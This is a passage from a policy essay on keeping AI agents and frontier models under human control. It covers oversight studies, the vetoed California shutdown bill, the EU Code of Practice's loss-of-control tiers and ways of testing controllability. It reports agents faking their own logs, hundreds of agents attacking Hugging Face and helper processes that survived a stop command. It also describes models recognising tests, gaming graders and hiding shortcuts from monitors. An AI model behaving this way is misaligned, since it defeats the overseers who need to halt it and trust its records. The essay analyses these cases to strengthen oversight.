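Those radiologists had to judge each case, whereas an overseer of an agent more often has to watch a process and notice that something is missing or out of place. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested this kind of monitoring with students who watched instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had an automated aid that usually alerted them to events but sometimes failed to. On the events that the aid missed, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. The participants weren't pilots, but the result suggests that people who rely on alerts may overlook problems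 that don't trigger one.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when the person was better than the AI and to reduce it when the AI was better. This suggests that having a person check individual outputs will help less as systems improve, at least on tasks where the AI makes fewer mistakes than its overseer. The person may still be needed for reasons other than accuracy, such as having the authority to halt the system.

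Several changes to the design of oversight might reduce over-reliance on AI. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing with 199 people, for example by making them decide before they saw the AI's recommendation. This reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did, though it did not remove it. People liked the most effective designs least, so a deployer that surveys its staff about the software may switch off the features that most reduce over-reliance.

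Another option is to plant errors and see whether overseers catch them. Airports already do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to check that screeners notice them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that this kind of test matters to regulators because effective oversight is harder to verify with a checklist than documentation or cybersecurity. A company can tick every item and still have overseers who miss most errors. For the recruitment agent, an inspector could slip 50 wrongly scored applications into a week's work and count how many the recruiters correct, but there is no agreed passing mark.

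Training is the more common remedy, but it is unclear what the training should contain. A speaker quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* said there was little literature on how to improve judges' handling of AI advice. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies require, and that the presence of a human can lend legitimacy to a flawed system. Green would require agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a strict regulator could ask providers for similar evidence.

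### Laws that would require a shutdown

Article 14 focuses on how a system is used, whereas California's legislature tried to require a stop function for the model itself. Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill would have required that, before training began, developers be able to carry out a "full shutdown" if the model proved dangerous. This shutdown would have covered training runs and all copies and derivatives under the developer's control.

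In the terms used earlier, this was a capability rule, although the largest penalties depended on harm or an imminent risk to public safety. For a first offence, they could reach 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, and for later offences 30%. If that computation cost $200 million, the maximum would be $20 million for a first offence and $60 million for a later one.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI was developing. None of these reasons is an argument against being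 able to shut a model down. His objection about high-risk settings and critical decisions is close to the reasoning behind the AI Act, which requires a stop function for risky uses, whatever the size of the model.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied on disclosure. In July 2025 he agreed to an amendment that would have required developers to disclose whether they could fully shut down a model in a critical incident. The committee stressed that developers would not have to have that ability. The disclosure requirement was gone by September, when an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the bill's requirements without any duty to be able to shut down a model or to disclose whether one can. Large developers must still describe in their published frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They may mention a shutdown procedure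 there, but the law does not require one.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 (Senate Bill 212) changed in a similar way. The bill as introduced would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. The enacted law instead requires the deployer to write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as that of the US standards agency NIST. The deployer can do this after the system is running.

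The incidents of summer 2026 revived the argument over the veto. Wiener told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI argued that the bill would have led to mandatory audits and measures against loss of control. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed the bill, said they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna argued for federal regulation instead.

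The shutdown duty alone probably would not have prevented the attack. The agents ran on OpenAI's own systems, where the company presumably had ways to halt them. According to Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and the test that led to the attack took place in June and July. If so, the harder problem was recognising that something was wrong and deciding to act. SB 1047's audit and risk-assessment provisions are more relevant to that problem than its shutdown provision.

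### Released weights and harmful halts

A common objection to shutdown mandates is that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The drafters of both California bills accepted this. SB 1047 limited its full shutdown requirement to copies the developer controls, and the July 2025 amendment to SB 53 exempted developers who no longer control their models. Such a mandate therefore falls mainly on companies that keep their weights private, which can already cut off most users by closing access. Wiener himself told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle", since anyone can download and alter open models, many of which come from abroad.

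The objection is strong against a duty on developers, but much weaker against one on deployers. The wholesaler can stop an open-weight model that it runs on its own server, and Article 14 would require its recruitment system to allow this. But a deployer cannot stop anyone else's copy. The developer last has full control when it decides whether to release the weights, so for a model that might be dangerous no matter who runs it, a shutdown rule cannot replace an assessment before release.

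Stopping a system can also do damage. A misbehaving AI system that balances a power grid may still be preventing blackouts. SB 1047 required developers to take into account that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, and Montana's original bill contained a similar provision. ESMA has warned that cancelling every trading order at once can disturb a market. Halting an office agent after it deletes an old record but before it writes the new one can lose both.

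This is an argument for the AI Act's wording, which requires the system to halt in a safe state. To meet that requirement, someone must decide beforehand what the safe state is, build a way to reach it and keep a fallback ready, such as manual control of the grid or recruiters who can read applications. The fallback becomes more expensive as the organisation depends more on the system.

### An agent that takes 40 actions a minute

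Suppose the wholesaler's recruitment agent takes 40 actions a minute, such as opening a file, looking up a qualification or recording a score. After an update it starts rejecting everyone with a foreign diploma. A recruiter notices after five minutes, and it takes one more minute to halt the agent. By then it has taken

40 × (5 + 1) = 240 actions.

If each application takes 20 actions, the last of which sends the answer, 12 applicants have had a decision from a faulty agent. The number of actions is the agent's speed multiplied by the time it takes to notice the fault and halt the agent. Changing one quantity at a time shows where the effort is best spent:

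| Change | Calculation | Actions before the halt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 × (5 + 1) | 240 |
| Halt takes one second | 40 × (5 + 1/60) | about 201 |
| Recruiter notices after one minute | 40 × (1 + 1) | 80 |
| Agent limited to 10 actions a minute | 10 × (5 + 1) | 60 |

An almost instant stop button prevents only 39 actions, because most of the damage happens before anyone presses it. Noticing the problem sooner helps much more, but the cockpit experiment gives little reason to expect a person to do so reliably. A separate program could monitor for warning signs, such as a sudden rise in rejections, and pause the agent automatically. ISO/IEC's definition of controllability allows such a controller. Article 14 still requires human oversight, so the program can support the recruiter but not replace her.

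Agents running in parallel can take many more actions in the same time. According to Mission Local, about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. At 40 actions a minute each, they would take 168,000 actions in six minutes. In Rotterdam, four helper processes at the same speed would have taken 6,400 actions in the forty minutes after the engineer pressed stop. An operator therefore needs a current list of every process the agent has started and a stop command that reaches all of them. The simplest way to stop them all may be to give the processes a shared credential that one person can revoke.

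Requiring approval can stop an action before it happens, but it takes time. The agent takes 2,400 actions an hour, so one recruiter approving all of them would have 1.5 seconds for each. If she approves only the 120 final decisions, she has 30 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read an application. At three minutes per decision, the company would need six recruiters to keep up. It could slow the agent down, or require approval only for rejections, since a mistaken invitation harms the applicant less than a mistaken rejection. People who have to approve too much start approving out of habit, and the mammography results suggest that they then catch few mistakes.

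Making actions reversible often takes less effort than requiring approval for them. If the system holds every rejection for 24 hours before sending it, the recruiter who halts the agent after six minutes can cancel them all before any applicant receives a wrong answer, just as a trading firm can cancel orders that haven't been executed. The delay helps only if someone discovers the fault within those 24 hours. Databases can similarly mark records as deleted and erase them later. Approvals are worth the time for actions that are hard to reverse, such as a payment to an outside account.

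An agent should not be able to override its limits or edit its records. The wholesaler told its first agent not to delete anything but gave it passwords that allowed deletion, so the limit depended on the agent following its instructions. If the database had blocked the command, nothing would have been deleted. Recital 73 describes this kind of limit when it refers to constraints that the system cannot override. The agents in the OpenAI incident faked parts of their own activity logs, so a log that an agent can edit is poor evidence of what it did, even if the deployer keeps it for the full six months.

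The company also has to test whether the arrangement works before needing it. In a test like the yearly one for trading firms' kill functionality, the company would run the agent and all its helpers at full speed, introduce a fault without telling the recruiter on duty, and count how many actions the agent takes before everything has stopped.

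## Managing the risk of losing control of a frontier model

A recruiter who can halt her own agent has no influence over the general-purpose model that powers it, which may also power agents at thousands of other companies. If that model can evade monitoring programs, all those companies have the same problem. Article 55 of the AI Act therefore places duties on the providers of models with systemic risk.

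### Four duties and a cycle

The first paragraph of the article, set out in the European Union's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires a provider to:

- (a) evaluate its model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
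- (c) track, document and report serious incidents, a duty that has its own section below;
- (d) provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

None of these duties mentions stopping a model or sets an acceptable level of risk. Duty (b) covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, which supports the Commission's view that the duties begin during training. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so Article 55 does not settle the dispute over testing.

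Under the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's Code of Practice, a provider first writes a framework that describes how it will manage systemic risk. For each model, it then identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process.

A provider must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Providers have two weeks to give that notice, so a company may have only six weeks to finish the framework after calculating that notice is required, while the model is still in training.

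The provider must complete the full cycle before it releases the model. It must normally update its assessment of its most capable models on the market at least every six months, though it can skip an update if the model has not changed or if a more capable one will replace it within a month. Between full cycles, it runs lighter, often automated tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training compute or a wider release. A serious incident or near miss can also require a new cycle.

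### What a provider has to look for

Every signatory must assess four risks: loss of control; help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or critical infrastructure.

The Code distinguishes a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do). The items below are the most relevant to loss of control. The examples show how they might appear in an agent like the Rotterdam wholesaler's.

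| What the provider examines | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evading human oversight | Capability | The agent deletes orders in a way that the monitoring program does not flag |
| Reasoning about itself, including whether it is in a test | Capability | The agent obeys stop commands in tests but not at work |
| Copying itself or altering the environment it runs in | Capability | The agent starts copies that the stop command does not reach |
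| Automating AI research and development | Capability | The agent trains another model that nobody has assessed |
| Misalignment with human intent | Propensity | The agent deletes orders although the wholesaler forbade it |
| Resisting changes to its goals, or seeking power | Propensity | The agent restores its passwords after the engineer revokes them |
| Colluding with other AI systems | Propensity | Helper processes hide one another's deletions |

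A model that can hide its actions but never does poses a different problem from one that often ignores instructions but is easy to catch. The provider needs to know about both problems, since a change in training could lead the first model to start hiding its actions.

The Code also lists access to tools, computing power and the level of human oversight as possible sources of risk. Although the chapter applies to models and not to systems, signatories accept that their assessments should include the software and architecture around a model where these are reasonably foreseeable. Helper processes like those in Rotterdam are foreseeable. For each risk, the provider must then write scenarios describing how the harm could occur.

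### Analysing the risk

A provider begins the analysis with information that does not depend on its own model, such as incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews. It then tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be.

The estimate may be a number, a range or a word such as "moderate". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, describes expected harm from known misalignment as low, unknown severe misalignment pervading a model as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from such misalignment as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It is hard to say what evidence would prove "somewhat likely" wrong, but a precise percentage could make a guess look like a measurement.

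Signatories must test at or beyond the state of the art. Testers have to draw out the model's full abilities, give it the tools customers are likely to give it, and reduce the chance that it deliberately underperforms. They need access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The next section discusses whether such tests can prove that a model is under control.

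Qualified independent evaluators must test the model in addition to the provider, with two exceptions. The provider does not need them if the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. It also does not need them if it searched for evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, the provider must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

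The first exception has a gap because a model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the cycle, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This does little for a company at the frontier, because its new model must score no higher than the reference on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially add to the risk.

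An independent evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. This may be hard to achieve in a field with few customers, because an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer has a reason to please it. The AI Office held a workshop on the problem, which is the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. After release, signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to their riskiest models, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

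### Tiers and safety margins

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, a provider sets tiers, which are levels of capability that correspond to levels of risk. Tiers are compulsory for loss of control and the other three listed risks. They must be measurable, and at least one must always be beyond what the model has reached. In its framework, the provider must describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. It must also justify its claim that these tiers keep the risk acceptable.

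Providers must define risk tiers by capability and may also include propensities. Defining tiers by capability works well for weapons, because a model that cannot help design a pathogen is not dangerous in that respect, however badly it behaves. It works less well for loss of control, because a moderately capable model that often ignores stop commands could cause more trouble than a stronger one that obeys them, yet would be in a lower tier. The provider would still have to examine the disobedience in its analysis, but would not have to base a tier on it.

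A safety margin must allow for weaknesses in the tests, improvements in the model after testing, and safeguards that fail or are circumvented. The Code does not say how large the margin should be.

### Following a tier through the cycle

In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, critical capability levels mark the threats that call for the strictest governance and safeguards. In April 2026 the company added an earlier tier, called tracked capability levels. According to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reaching a tracked level triggers proportionate assessment and mitigation when a risk is significant but not yet critical.

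Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies both kinds to loss of control. A tracked level passes through the stages of the Code's cycle roughly as follows:

1. *Identify.* The company sets out threat models, the routes by which people could lose control of the model.
2. *Analyse.* It assesses the model against the critical level and the tracked level. It adds a broader assessment of loss of control, with the assumptions behind it, and a check for cheating and overreach. On AI research, it found no significant end-to-end acceleration, although some components are becoming automated with people still involved.
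3. *Judge.* The company makes what Google DeepMind (2025) calls "explicit determinations of risk acceptability".
4. *Mitigate.* Its measures include "AI control", which covers monitoring the model and preventing harmful actions.
5. *Repeat.* New capabilities, tools or incidents can send the model back to the first stage.

A hypothetical example shows how a developer could use two such levels to decide whether to release a model. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model described earlier tests how often the model can complete a forbidden action without a standard monitoring program noticing. The developer sets the tracked level at 10% of attempts and the critical level at 30%. The model succeeds in 48 of 200 attempts, or 24%, so it has exceeded the tracked level but seems to be below the critical one.

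But 200 attempts give only a rough estimate. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 200) ≈ 0.06,

or six percentage points. The developer adds another four points because users may find better ways to prompt the model than its testers did. The total is 24 + 6 + 4 = 34%, so it treats the model as having reached the critical level. Under its framework, it can then sell the model only with safeguards that keep the success rate below 5%. For these later tests it runs more attempts and uses a margin of three points.

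| Round | Success rate | With margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard monitoring | 24% | 34% | Critical level reached, so no release without stronger safeguards |
| 2. Stronger monitoring program | 4% | 7% | Above 5%, so still no release |
| 3. Model also blocked from starting processes on other machines | 1% | 4% | Acceptable, so release |
| 4. Six months later, with new tools | 3% | 6% | No longer acceptable |

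Without a margin, the developer would have compared 24% with its critical level of 30% and could have released the model after the first round without stronger safeguards. If it had applied a margin only in the first round, it would have released the model after the second round and would have had no reason to act on a result of 3% six months later. The size of the margin can therefore matter as much as the tier.

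### When the risk is unacceptable

A signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it does not, or can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must take measures before proceeding. It must keep the model off the market, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. It must also add safeguards and identify, analyse and judge the risks again.

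In the fourth round of the example, the model is already on sale. The developer might not have to withdraw it, because switching off the new tools could bring the rate back down to 1%. The provider initially decides what is "necessary".

Safeguards can include filtering the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, and initially giving access only to vetted customers. Under the Code, safeguards should also withstand attempts to remove them, for instance by fine-tuning the model.

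The cybersecurity duty adds protection against theft and against the model itself. Signatories must plan for outside attackers as capable as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. They must also plan for insider threats, which the Code defines to include AI models. One listed measure is a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop a model from copying its own weights elsewhere. A provider that omits a listed measure must achieve the same objective another way.

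A model is exempt from these security commitments if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief could download the stronger model instead, but less sense for containment, because a weaker model that breaks out of its sandbox can still damage someone's systems. The provider would have to address that risk under its general safety commitments.

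The Code separates the job of running the risky business from the jobs of monitoring, overseeing and checking how the company manages the risk. A provider can show it has done this properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk management does not also run research or product development. In the example, a head of product who is losing sales every week should not choose the three-point margin. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) finds that the division of responsibilities is the part of this commitment that most needs clarification, and provides a checklist for it.

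### Who has signed, and what a signature is worth

Article 55 is binding, and providers may rely on the voluntary Code to demonstrate compliance with it until a harmonised European standard is published. Following such a standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, to the extent that the standard covers the duties. Following the Code has a weaker effect. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory could therefore, in principle, carry out every measure in the Code and still breach the Act.

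The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list. The list does not group signatories by chapter, and companies without a systemic-risk model can choose whether to sign the safety chapter. xAI signed only that chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties.

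A provider that has not signed the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a gap analysis comparing the provider's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that such providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code.

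In practice, the Code is therefore a benchmark even for providers that have not signed it. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional Article 55 questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, concludes that the Office expects them either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

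Signatories will be invited to sign any new version of the Code. They can withdraw at any time, but withdrawing does not end their duties under Article 55. If the Act does not cover a model in testing, breaking the Code's commitment to use a sandbox would not by itself be unlawful, so OpenAI's signature does not settle the argument over the attack on Hugging Face.

The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years. Under the European Union's amendments of July 2026, the Commission must assess whether codes of practice cover the duties in Article 55 and publish its assessment of their adequacy.

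### Criteria that providers write themselves

The most contested part of this design is that each company sets its own tiers. Suppose a second developer has an identical model but sets its critical level at 40%. Its result, including the margin, is also 34%, so it can release the model without the stronger safeguards that the first developer had to add. Both companies may be following the Code if each can justify its level. The AI Office can challenge a justification, but the Code contains no standard level for comparison.

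Critics see this as close to self-regulation. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Office is enforcing against definitions that it has little power over and that are hard to compare. Developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds a similar problem with biological risk, where methods, baselines and reporting formats differ between providers. Comparisons are probably harder still for loss of control, where even the definitions are disputed.

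The Code's wording adds to the difficulty because it defines best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best. It defines the state of the art as research, governance and technology that go beyond best practice. A company that falls behind its competitors is therefore easy to criticise, but if all of them use weak tests, the definition of best practice provides no independent standard. Regulators could still point to better methods in outside research.

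The defence for not setting a number is that nobody yet knows the right one. The Code says that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge", and it allows for providers to discover better ones. A trading firm can test its kill functionality at twice its highest message volume because message volume is easy to count, but there is no equally accepted measure of how close a model is to escaping control. If the Commission set a number now, developers might train their models to pass the test without making them easier to control, and changing the rule could take years. In 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

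This is a good argument for letting tiers change, but a weaker one for letting companies decide alone when to change them. Anthropic's 2026 report lists thresholds that are new since its previous report, covering the automation of AI research and biological and chemical weapons. A company might move a threshold because it has learned something, or because its next model would otherwise cross the old one. Signatories must explain every change to their frameworks, so the AI Office can ask for the reason. The office needs enough experts to judge the answer. The chairs who led the drafting called for its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

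Some proposals would leave the tiers with companies but reduce their discretion elsewhere. Martino Lena suggests a public taxonomy that would make developers' choices visible without dictating them. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) goes further. Although Microsoft has signed the Code, it now wants governments to set safety standards and test the most advanced models before release, with the force of law. It argues that these models' risks are less understood and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack.

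Common tests may be achievable sooner than common tiers. If both developers in the example had to report results from the same test, the AI Office could see that one was selling a model with results similar to those of a model the other had held back, and ask why.

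## Showing that a system is under control

A common test would give the AI Office comparable scores for every model, but the scores would measure only how each model behaved in the test. Providers can also show that a model meets a technical standard, or submit records from its use, a written safety argument or the findings of outside investigators. Each kind of evidence supports a narrower claim than "people can control this system". If the broader claim remains unproven, the outcome depends on who had to prove it.

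### Who bears the burden of proof

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, its provider has to show that it meets the AI Act's requirements, including the one on human oversight. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) describes two ways of doing this. The provider can assess its own system ("internal control"), or an independent certification body (a "notified body") can assess it. Hiring software falls under internal control. The company that built the wholesaler's recruitment agent would therefore compile the evidence, sign a declaration of conformity and keep the file ready in case a national authority asked for it, but nobody outside the company would have to test the stop button before the first sale.

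Providers of general-purpose models must also show that they comply, through the Code or by other means, and the AI Office can test models itself. But the Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider broke the Act intentionally or negligently. A provider with no test results cannot show that it assessed its risks, but if it has results that look good, the Commission has to find any flaws in them.

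In California and New York, more of the burden of proof falls on the state. A developer does not need approval to release a model, and the attorney general must sue to obtain a civil penalty. The state would usually try to prove that the developer failed to publish or report required information or to follow its own framework, and the developer would not have to prove that people can control the model.

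California's act does not require an audit either. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but a company that uses them very little can meet this requirement by saying so. Developers covered by Illinois's Senate Bill 315 need to check separately whether that act requires an audit.

### Technical standards

The most relevant standard is TS 8200, the specification on controllability. ISO/IEC published the first edition in April 2024, and BSI still lists it as current. Besides the two conditions for controllability, it covers how control passes between parties, the cost of the transfer, how to react to uncertainty during it, and how to verify and validate the result. When a recruiter takes over from the wholesaler's agent, for example, the cost includes the minutes when nobody processes applications, and the uncertainty is about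 which applicants the agent has already answered.

The intended users of ISO/IEC TS 8200 include regulators, auditors and procurement officers. A hospital buying triage software could use it to write a contract that specifies which instructions the software must accept and how long a handover to staff may take. But the document is a technical specification, which ISO publishes when a subject is still developing or experts cannot yet agree on a full international standard. Unlike a harmonised European standard, it creates no legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act. It also offers a general framework, so a buyer can't infer how quickly a product stops from a supplier's statement that it follows TS 8200.

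Even a detailed checklist can rely on the wrong kind of evidence. Buscemi and colleagues translate the Act's requirements into concrete checks and divide these into controls, which examine procedures and safeguards, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. Their list, which they don't present as exhaustive, has seven checks for human oversight. All seven are controls, so none of them measures how a system behaves. For technical robustness, five of the seven checks are tests.

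One of the oversight checks is to confirm that a human operator can take control of the system at any time. An assessor in Rotterdam might have watched the engineer press stop, seen the main process halt and marked the check as passed. The robustness checks include deliberately introducing faults in an environment that resembles real operation. Testing the stop function this way would have had a good chance of exposing the four helper processes.

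### Model evaluations

Tests provide direct evidence of behaviour, but they cannot prove that a failure never happens. Suppose a developer gives a model 3,000 stop commands and it obeys every one. If the model actually ignores a share *p* of such commands, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^3000. This chance falls to 5% when

*p* ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%.

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model ignores no more than about one command in a thousand. If customers issue 200,000 stop commands a day, that still allows for 200 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

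The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, among the main limits of outside testing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises earlier joint work with OpenAI, in which researchers found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected their behaviour. If the model in the example obeys because it recognises the test, three million tests would only measure its test behaviour more precisely.

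Training can make the problem worse. The same joint work showed that, as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over what users had asked for. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. A rising score therefore may not mean that a model has become more obedient.

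One response is to read a model's written reasoning as well as its answers, but training can make this evidence unreliable too. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts in a thousand tasks and mentions 90 of them in its reasoning. Its developer then penalises it for mentioning shortcuts there, and it still takes 100 but mentions only 60. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would detect a third fewer shortcuts, which would look like an improvement, but it would now miss 40 instead of 10.

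The timing of a test also matters. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise during that time. Testing a finished model also cannot show whether the company monitors the model everywhere staff use it, or how staff respond to a warning.

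Some evaluators have had access to unreleased models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the non-profit evaluator METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from misaligned agents inside the companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including the models' unedited reasoning. Such results go out of date quickly, because the companies may have stronger models within a few months.

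### Records from use

Records from real work avoid some of the difficulties of tests because they cover the model doing its actual job. They can show whether a particular stop command worked, how long it took and what the agent did in the meantime. Buscemi and colleagues recommend logs that reveal any tampering, which would have been useful in the OpenAI incident, where agents faked parts of their own records.

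The difficulty lies in interpreting a record with few failures. Suppose the wholesaler's monitoring program flags eight forbidden actions in a month. To find out how many it misses, the company plants 100 forbidden actions of the same kind, and the program flags 80. If it catches real ones at the same rate, the true number is about

8 / 0.80 = 10.

But if the program catches only 20% of the planted actions, the same eight flags suggest about 40 forbidden actions. A provider therefore reveals very little by reporting eight violations unless it also says how good its monitoring is. Even the estimate of 40 may be too low, because staff can plant only the violations they have thought of.

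METR's planned work at OpenAI addresses both parts of the problem. According to an OpenAI text quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. METR has also helped to stress-test a monitor and has preliminarily agreed to assess one again.

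A clean record is weak evidence of how a system will behave under new conditions. If a wholesaler's AI agent has never wrongly deleted an order, it may simply have lacked the password needed to delete one. If the wholesaler gives it the password in March, its record from January and February does little to show how it will behave with that access.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each, so that a critic can challenge a specific step. Apollo Research's project at OpenAI illustrates the structure. Mowshowitz reproduces the four claims it will examine:

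1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls.
2. Strong evaluations and adversarial tests do not bring out such subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

The second and third claims depend partly on the fourth. If subversive reasoning can go unnoticed, a record with no attempts at subversion may mean only that nobody noticed them. The first claim depends less on catching subversion as it happens, but an investigator needs training data and records to check it.

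Combining claims can make an argument much stronger if they are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training has made a model subversive and a 10% chance that monitoring would miss it. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both is 1%. But if one training mistake could cause both, the chance may be as high as 10%. For example, training that rewards a model for hiding its shortcuts could make it deceptive and leave fewer traces for a monitor to find. A regulator reading a safety case should therefore ask what could make several of its claims false at once.

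Outside review can test the argument as well as the data. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about catastrophic risk from automated research. It published a review and then an update, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated. Anthropic's next report covered models from July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

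*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how much the wording of a public report can matter. Anthropic stated in its public report that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement was compatible with the estimate, but readers could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

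### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR could make that comparison because it had seen the private report. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to give assessors much more of this kind of access, under agreements that no law required. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The company said it wanted to narrow the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

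The terms differ considerably. The details of METR's arrangement at Anthropic come from the company's statements, quoted in a Ukrainian news article by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions for that pilot.

| Assessor | Access | What it may publish |
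|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Its own assessments, without a company veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture |
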